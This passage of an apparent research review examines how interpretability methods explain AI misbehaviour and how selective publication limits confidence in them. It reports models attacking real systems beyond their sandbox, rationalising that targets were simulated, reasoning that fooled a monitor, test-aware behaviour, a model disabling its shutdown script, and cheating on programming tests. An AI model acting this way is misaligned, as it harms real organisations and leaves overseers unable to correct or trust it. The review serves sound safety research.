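The first two groups behaved as their descriptions suggest. The fall from 28% to 12% was only from 14 replies to 6, which could be partly chance, but the rise to 90% is far too large to be chance. The labels in quotation marks were less reliable. Silencing a group labelled as a safety mechanism eliminated the harmful replies, and silencing one labelled as unsafe doubled them. The program had found neurons that affect harmful replies, but anyone who trusted every label would have predicted some of the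 effects backwards.

OpenAI researchers have used attribution in a similar way without building graphs. OpenAI had earlier found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. In follow-up work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then become misaligned on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For every feature $i$ and prompt token $t$, they estimated how much the feature had contributed to an answer:

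$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the model's activation and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much less likely a small change in the activation would make the answer. The score is high if the feature is more active than usual and makes the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, so a feature that contributed equally to both had a difference of zero.

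They repeated this with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both studies. It is associated with provocative and extreme language, and amplifying it in well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

The method scores whole answers, so it doesn't need a single decisive token. But it doesn't show what activated the provocative feature or what steps followed, so it falls short of a usable explanation. It also requires a model that sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt, and a grader who can tell the difference.

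### How long agent tasks differ

None of these studies traced deception, sabotage or concealment by an agent during a long task. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used a much simpler setting in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted as deceptive any reply that didn't reveal the word, though the model may simply have been following the instruction.

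Suppressing ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret, but amplifying the same features also made it reveal the word in half of those cases. The researchers had chosen the features by testing whether steering them reversed the model's reply, so the later success of steering is weak evidence that the features represent deception.

The closest evidence on agents concerns an ordinary error. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operate live websites by choosing each action from a list. In about a third of 2,071 actions, the model tried to use something that wasn't on the list, such as a search box that didn't exist. The researchers didn't build transcoder graphs, but they tested several of the conditions that the successful cases relied on.

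One of those conditions is a close comparison, which the harmful-framing study could make by adding or removing one statement. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, but this produced the error in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. This shows that close comparisons are hard to construct for this kind of agent.

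The cases also differ in where the cause was found. In the refusal and jailbreak cases, everything relevant was in one short request. On the websites, garbling the list of actions often had no effect, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same item before and could recover it from its history. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes an unsafe disclosure caused mainly by an instruction stored in the agent's memory. In another example, a series of messages built up a pretext before a later user instruction became the main cause. The benchmark locates these causes in the record of the task, not inside the model.

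Features and small circuits also worked less well. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text gave no clearly interpretable features for the website errors, and the best change to selected attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the errors. A probe could often predict an error before the agent began to write, and steering along its direction corrected 85% of errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the list. These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder trained on agents' activity might do better.

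Deliberate misconduct may also differ from the traced behaviours in other ways, though these have to be inferred. A refusal begins with a recognisable word, but an agent could sabotage a program through many small edits that each look reasonable, so an investigator would first have to work out which tokens to trace. Lindsey and colleagues also had a good idea of what the model was doing in the backwards-reasoning and hidden-goal cases, whereas someone investigating an agent might not know that anything was wrong. A goal that became active only in rare circumstances would not appear in 100 ordinary dialogues.

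A model's secrecy may be less of an obstacle to tracing its behaviour than it seems. The model trained to please reward models had learned not to reveal its motive, but the relevant features were active in every dialogue. Refusal could be reduced to a small circuit, while sycophancy was harder to reduce in the same model and in equally simple conversations, so the difficulty depends on the behaviour as well as on the length of the task.

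## What do investigations of real misbehaviour rely on?

Researchers who study refusals or jailbreaks can pick examples that suit their method, but investigators of an incident have to explain whatever happened. When Anthropic investigated in 2026 why Claude models had attacked real computer systems, it mainly read what the models had written, questioned them, and reran edited versions of the transcripts. It also examined some of the models' activations, but circuit tracing isn't among the methods it lists.

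### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

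The model had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

The investigators first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. They showed each output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

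They then returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, edited the evidence, and let it continue. When the evidence included signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When the evidence included an outright statement that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

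Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. Adding a record showing that the business was long established hardly changed how often the model engaged with the company's system (69% of runs without the record and 67% with it). A banner prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The attack therefore seems to have depended on the model's assumption that it had permission.

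These experiments resemble interventions on features, but the investigators changed the text rather than the activations, so the results don't show which internal steps led from the evidence to the action. The method does work on very long transcripts, though. The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions, far more text than an attribution graph can cover.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. The best clue came from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. The version with more training on alignment tasks, such as accepting that a task is impossible, averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. This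 suggests that more of this training may reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

### Turning activations into text

The investigators used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. The template lens extends the J-lens to longer words, and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language.

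An NLA reconstructs an activation from text, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs it from features. The text is easy to read, but it could contain false statements and still help with the reconstruction overall. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, which means they produce claims with no basis in the activation.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA text described something as real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. For example, the model called a payment page simulated while the NLA text described it as a real Stripe page. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" also appeared slightly more often in the template lens output when the model called its environment simulated, at 11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

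Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. That seems right, because the difference in the template lens is small and the NLA result has no matched control, so it is hard to know how often such text would appear by mistake.

The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it answered questions about its actions. To reduce the effect of random errors, they ran the NLA five times on each answer and required a signal in at least three runs. They found a signal in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so an NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

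They did try a comparison for another model involved in the incidents, which often said that it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway. Ten of 210 such answers had a stable rationalisation signal, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped had none. This difference could be due to chance if the comparison group was small. With only 15 answers, for instance, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signals even if the underlying rate were the same.

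*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the move towards such tools, points out that one can't trace which part of an activation led to an NLA's explanation. An attribution graph, by contrast, identifies the sources of each feature's input. An NLA's explanation also doesn't show that the information it describes affected what the model did next. To test that, the investigators would have needed to change the activations, and they don't list this among their methods.

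Investigators put the most trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This evidence also has obvious problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was promised privacy and in 13% otherwise. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the reasoning and about 50% when investigators removed it.

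### Simpler methods in other investigations

Internal tools made a clearer difference when Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

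Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with awareness of being tested. They subtracted it while the model ran,

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The original tests had therefore made the model look better than it was, but the result doesn't explain how the model recognised a test or how that changed its answer. The intervention only partly removed the problem, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate one would see in ordinary use.

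Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than complex methods, and that sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort researchers had put into them.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained another case without examining the model's internals. While working through mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

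### Finding a planted behaviour

Investigators can't compare tools fairly on real incidents, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Auditing exercises avoid this problem by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking investigators to find it. In 2025, three of four teams found the goal of the reward-pleasing model that Lindsey and colleagues later traced. With so few teams, the result is weak evidence of how much the internal tools helped.

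In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either examples of suitable replies or a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

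The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's activations. It used another language model to write many different passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. Similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

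The researchers also tested five internal tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 percentage points |
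| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

The internal tools made almost no difference on average across all 56 models. But this average includes steering towards honesty, which reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Judging from the figures, the other four tools improved the success rate by about 3 points on average, and activation oracles were among the best.

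Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they were useful in some cases. For example, one model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders, helped by features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that didn't use activations.

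The investigating agent sometimes missed misbehaviour even when it had relevant features. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and didn't find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

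The benchmark has other limits as a guide to real incidents. The researchers planted the behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside the model than ordinary training does. They also didn't test attribution graphs. Finally, the benchmark tests whether tools can uncover hidden behaviours, but investigators of an incident already know what the model did and need to explain why. A tool that does badly on the benchmark could still help them do that.

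### Changes of priority at two laboratories

Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026) described a substantial shift in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies of model cognition at other levels of detail.

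A model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations could help catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't show.

Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents such as the four attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and affected real people and organisations. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability research.

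Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, partly because some of its predictions about sparse autoencoders had failed. Its researchers had expected classifiers based on a few interpretable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but in tests on detecting harmful intent, the classifiers generally did not. Using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly.

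Nanda and colleagues now think they spent too much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing what a given improvement would let them do. They recommend choosing a practical task, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on the task. They suggest circuit tracing as a standard tool for researchers who already have cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs. They also still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's features for known and unknown entities.

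Nanda had gone further in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Others continued to pursue it. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.

### The case for continuing

The best argument for continuing to attempt full reverse-engineering is that researchers may have been studying the wrong parts. If most neurons are as understandable as Cammarata argues, researchers could study them directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders would then be weak evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible. However, Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and researchers have not yet used it to explain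 a real incident.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging every project by its immediate usefulness favours methods that improve a score over those that produce understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important scientific discoveries will be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and think some researchers should pursue open-ended work. But they expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it, and they recommend regular checks so that projects don't continue indefinitely without results.

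A practical task can also involve understanding. The hidden-goal exercise, for example, tested whether investigators could learn something true about a model that they didn't already know.

### A mismatch or a change of priorities?

DeepMind's decision is evidence that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to some of the tasks researchers hoped they would help with. It is weaker evidence against circuit tracing, because a feature can be a poor classifier and still be a useful step in an explanation. Anthropic's reasons for changing course have more to do with urgent new needs, and a team can stop trying to understand a whole model for now without concluding that the task is impossible.

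The incident investigation is more telling because Anthropic developed circuit tracing, had full access to the models, and wanted to know whether their statements matched their internal states, yet it relied on other methods. This suggests that circuit tracing in its current form is poorly suited to long agent runs, but the reason could be cost or a lack of suitable transcoders rather than the behaviour itself. Anthropic doesn't report any failed attempt to trace the attacks.

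Researchers could try to trace a single decision. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it acknowledged that a real upload would be wrong, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. If researchers could shorten the transcript while preserving this reversal, they could trace the words where it happens and test the result by intervention.

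## How does the choice of published cases affect confidence in the methods?

Most of the evidence for circuit tracing comes from cases that its developers chose to publish. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, and acknowledge that the examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample". How much this bias matters depends on what one wants to conclude from them.

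### Where selection enters

Researchers make at least seven choices on the way to a published explanation.

| Choice | Example from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Rhyming, adding and naming capitals |
| Prompt wording | "Answer in one word", added to the question about soup so that one token carries the answer |
| Output token | "And", which begins the unrequested verse after a poem |
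| Graph | The quarter or so that gave satisfying insight |
| Grouping of features | Putting a landmarks feature under "say Austin" instead of "Texas" |
| Intervention strength | Twice the usual activation for California, eight times for British Columbia |
| Publication | The cases that taught the researchers something interesting |

The choice of behaviour, wording, token and graph, and the decision to publish, can make a method seem to work more widely than it does. Worse, the choice of groups and strengths can make a wrong explanation look right.

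To limit selection bias, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups of features in advance and tried to choose each case before running the experiments meant to validate it. If they succeeded, they didn't pick cases because the interventions had worked. However, they didn't fix the intervention strengths in advance.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows how much this freedom can matter. Jacopin repeated part of the rhyming experiment on small open models, suppressing features for one rhyme and injecting a feature for a word with another. Jacopin tried eight strengths on each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the new rhyme multiplied the new word's probability by 33,860 instead of 3.5. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only about 0.9%, so reporting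 the ratio alone would have made a weak effect look very strong.

Trying many settings also gives a wrong explanation more chances to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 5% chance of appearing to pass at any one strength. Over eight strengths, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%,$$

if the results are independent. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be above 5%. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point about choosing a layer because an intervention there had a large effect, which biases the next test on that layer.

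### What ten successes can show

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey and colleagues) describes the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as ten investigations. Suppose a team traces prompts until it has ten good cases and publishes only those. If the method works on 90% of prompts, the team needs about 11 attempts. At 25% it needs about 40, and at 2% about 500. The published paper would look the same in each case, so the ten successes tell a reader almost nothing about which of these rates is right. They do rule out a rate of one in a million, because nobody could have read the roughly ten million graphs required.

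The ten successes are much better evidence about the cases themselves. If replacing "Texas" with "California" makes a model answer "Sacramento", the model has an internal step that represents the state, even if the researchers abandoned many other prompts. The unpublished failures matter when someone assumes the model handles other questions the same way. Lindsey and colleagues suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

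### What a clean result is worth

The missing success rate matters most when investigators examine a model and find nothing wrong. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that the method never raises a false alarm. If it catches a share $c$ of the dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c) + 0.9}.$$

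In a group of 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and the results would be as follows.

| Catch rate | Dangerous models missed | All models with a clean result | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 75 | 975 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |

With a catch rate of 90%, a clean result is very reassuring. With a catch rate of 5%, it barely changes the original 10%.

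To catch a dangerous model, investigators have to trace a prompt on which the dangerous behaviour is active, the graph has to show the behaviour, and someone has to recognise it. If the chances of these were 50%, 25% and 50%, the catch rate would be only about 6%. The 25% is Anthropic's estimate of how often the graphs work, and it would be a mistake to use it as the catch rate because it covers only the second step and comes mostly from ordinary prompts.

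The catch rate could also be higher than a quarter, since investigators can trace many prompts and need only one to reveal the problem. Ten independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of catching the problem, would miss a dangerous model only 5.6% of the time, and a clean result would then reduce the probability of danger to about 0.6%. But if the transcoder has no feature for the danger, all ten attempts will probably miss it, and the last nine will add almost no evidence.

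Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but give no numbers. They write that their methods might "get lucky" and catch a problem but would quite likely miss the computation that mattered. They say that finding nothing would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

A positive finding is worth more than a negative one. If a method never raised false alarms, a single detection would show that a model is dangerous, just as a single good case study shows that a mechanism exists, but real methods do raise false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a method that caught 25% of the dangerous models and also flagged 20% of the safe ones would flag 25 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. A flagged model would then have only a 12% chance of being dangerous.

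### One task, several circuits

Even a correct explanation of one prompt may not apply to a slightly different prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this on indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly.

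Their method, ACC++, works on attention heads and doesn't use a transcoder. It looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make a head stop attending to a given token. It then looks for the causes of those signals in turn. To compare two circuits, the researchers treated each as a set of parts and calculated the Jaccard distance,

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

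Two circuits with 100 parts each, of which they share 60, have 140 distinct parts between them and a distance of about 0.57.

Each of the three models used different circuits for different prompts in the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families depending on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by the prompt's wording. Gemma-2 2B showed weaker versions of both patterns, and its circuits varied almost as much among prompts with the same wording as across the whole set.

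GPT-2 small seems to find the right name in different ways for the two families of prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses that mark to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name comes first, so the mark doesn't help, and the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure instead. The same head copies the name in both cases, but its inputs are quite different.

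A researcher who traced only the sentence about Jack and Kelly could therefore have a correct explanation that fails when someone swaps the names, and could not tell this from that one graph. The difference between Pythia and GPT-2 also makes it risky to apply one model's explanation to another, even for the same sentence.

The circuits were still partly related. Franco and colleagues found the clearest families when they compared the exact signals that pass between components, and less distinct ones when they compared only the components or the connections. In Pythia, circuits for different wordings often used the same heads for the same jobs. The finding of "no single circuit" therefore depends partly on the level of detail, and a coarser explanation might cover more prompts. The researchers suggest using the most typical circuit from each family, which is a sensible compromise between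 tracing one prompt and averaging over all of them.

Two other results limit what the study can show about success rates. First, circuits for this task do worst on wrong answers, which the study left out. Second, even by a fairly low standard, an automated program found an interpretation for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. A signal counted as interpretable if a language model matched its description to relevant text significantly more often than to random text.

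### Replicating the poem

The rhyming couplet has had the most thorough follow-up of the published cases. According to Jacopin, Lindsey and colleagues had themselves injected a feature for a new word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same planning in the Qwen3 family in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen had worked on the original study and Hanna did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the check was not fully independent. They had a language model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, which reduced the risk that the Qwen3 models had memorised the couplets. The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time.

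The researchers then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The larger models usually wrote most of the second line without representing a particular rhyme word, then took the sound they needed from the first line near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for that sound, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the old words had. Planning did occur over shorter distances. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" before it wrote "an", which helped it choose "an" over "a".

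Jacopin studied smaller models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and got a graph that looked like the original result, in which the intervention had an effect at only one token. But that token was the last one before the rhyme, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was the line break before the whole line. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, though these effects were much smaller, so the peak was partly a result of intervening right next to the output.

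When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let Gemma 2 2B write the line, the injected word became the first word of 703 of the 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. A final experiment avoided transcoders by replacing the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

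The follow-ups show that one striking case was a poor guide to how language models in general write couplets. They don't refute the original finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the models they tested. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to read at the line break as models grow, although this doesn't prove that the models use it.

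Other replications have been more favourable, including Arora and colleagues' replication of the Texas step. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that several groups reproduced many of the original findings and that people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the write-up of its GPT-2 study, concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance. These results make it unlikely that the original cases worked only because of one laboratory's tools. But most of the groups began with a behaviour that someone had already explained, and the number of graphs does not measure how many behaviours have been explained.

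### Cherry-picking and existence proofs

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls. It credits the warning to the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who has argued that interpretability needs the rigour of engineering. Two peer-reviewed studies it describes would each have looked convincing alone, but they reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

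Simple test tasks create a related problem because researchers begin with a good idea of what to look for. Anyone can suggest a plausible procedure for working out whether Jack or Kelly received the basketball, but people use large language models for many tasks where nobody could write down the procedure. A method that does well on the simple tasks may depend on prior knowledge that researchers won't have for these other tasks. Researchers who judge their tools by simple examples will also tend to improve the best results instead of the typical ones.

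The main defence of selective publication is that a young science has to find out what exists before it can measure how common it is. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn, who both also worked on the Claude 3.5 Haiku paper, compare interpretability to early microscopy. When Robert Hooke saw cells, the pattern was too detailed to be noise or a flaw in the lens. It would have been a real discovery even if he had left hundreds of dull samples unreported. They call this the "signal of structure".

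They also argue that numbers can mislead when nobody knows what to measure. In some of Anthropic's own work on training dictionaries, the summary statistics looked promising, but researchers later examined the features themselves and found that the statistics had misled them. Demanding success rates could have a similar effect if it pushed researchers to define success as whatever was easiest to count.

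This is a good defence of publishing case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues disclosed how they selected theirs. But the comparison with Hooke supports only the claim that something exists. A microscope that gives a clear picture of one sample in four can prove that cells are real, but it would be a poor way to check that a water supply contains no bacteria.

Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not have come from anywhere else. Saliency maps, for example, can get their structure from the original image. Attribution graphs don't always meet the condition either, since their neat structure could come partly from the transcoder or from the person who grouped the features. The swap from Texas to California meets it much better than the diagram does, because the swap changed the original model's answer.

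### Remedies

The easiest improvement would be for papers to report how many prompts the researchers tried, where the prompts came from and what counted as success. The counts by Tan and colleagues show that this is feasible. The number tried is less useful if researchers can decide afterwards which attempts were only practice, so they would also need to fix the prompts and the stopping point in advance.

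Selection is very hard to detect afterward. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations of what would have had to differ for a system to reach another decision. It found that selected explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. Someone who repeats the stated procedure and gets the same result still can't tell whether the researchers left out alternatives. The paper concludes that the rules have to be set in advance. Its results concern a different kind of explanation, but the reasoning applies just as well to a published attribution graph.

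Lan and colleagues recommend testing methods on random or complete datasets and reporting the negative cases. Random prompts are less useful for circuit tracing because most ordinary text is dull, as Patel and colleagues found with Wikipedia snippets. Researchers could use a random sample to estimate the success rate and still choose their case studies freely. For safety, the sample should come from the behaviour in question, such as refusals or actions in long agent tasks.

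Published failures help other researchers see where a method breaks down. The paper that introduced circuit tracing included several, such as the jumbled password request. Its authors chose these to illustrate particular limitations, so the mix of successes and failures in the paper doesn't show how often the method works. Replications are also typically hard to publish, as BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* acknowledges. The call, for a 2026 workshop on interpreting language models, sets up a special track for them and asks for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and datasets.

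Sampling is also a problem in studies of the field's standards. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. The papers were chosen to cover the main types of method, without formal sampling, and the full list has not been published so that the papers' authors can check the annotations first. Any rate of overclaiming the study reports would therefore be only a rough guide to the field.

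Blind prediction makes each explanation more trustworthy, but readers still can't tell how many prompts the researchers gave up on. It also doesn't guarantee a good measure of success, as Jacopin's experiment with Gemma shows. Jacopin chose in advance to count the lines that ended in the new rhyme, and that count rose from 21 to 38 of 720. But many of those lines opened with the injected word and then repeated it or rhymed with it. Among lines that didn't contain the word, the count fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin reported both counts and labelled the second one exploratory.

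An earlier version of the same experiment used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to detect any effect smaller than about 40%. Questions about this from reviewers for the BlackboxNLP track led to a larger rerun, which showed that the injected word was moving to the start of the line.

Held-out tests can address both the choice of settings and the catch rate. Researchers could choose labels, layers and strengths on one set of prompts, then use them unchanged on another set and report those results. To measure the catch rate, they would need models with planted problems and a team that didn't know which models had them. Catching 29 out of 29 would be fairly good evidence of a catch rate above 90%, at least for problems like the planted ones, because a team with a true catch rate of 90% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. The 56 models in AuditBench would be enough for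 such a test if researchers added clean models for comparison, but nobody has yet reported trying it with attribution graphs.
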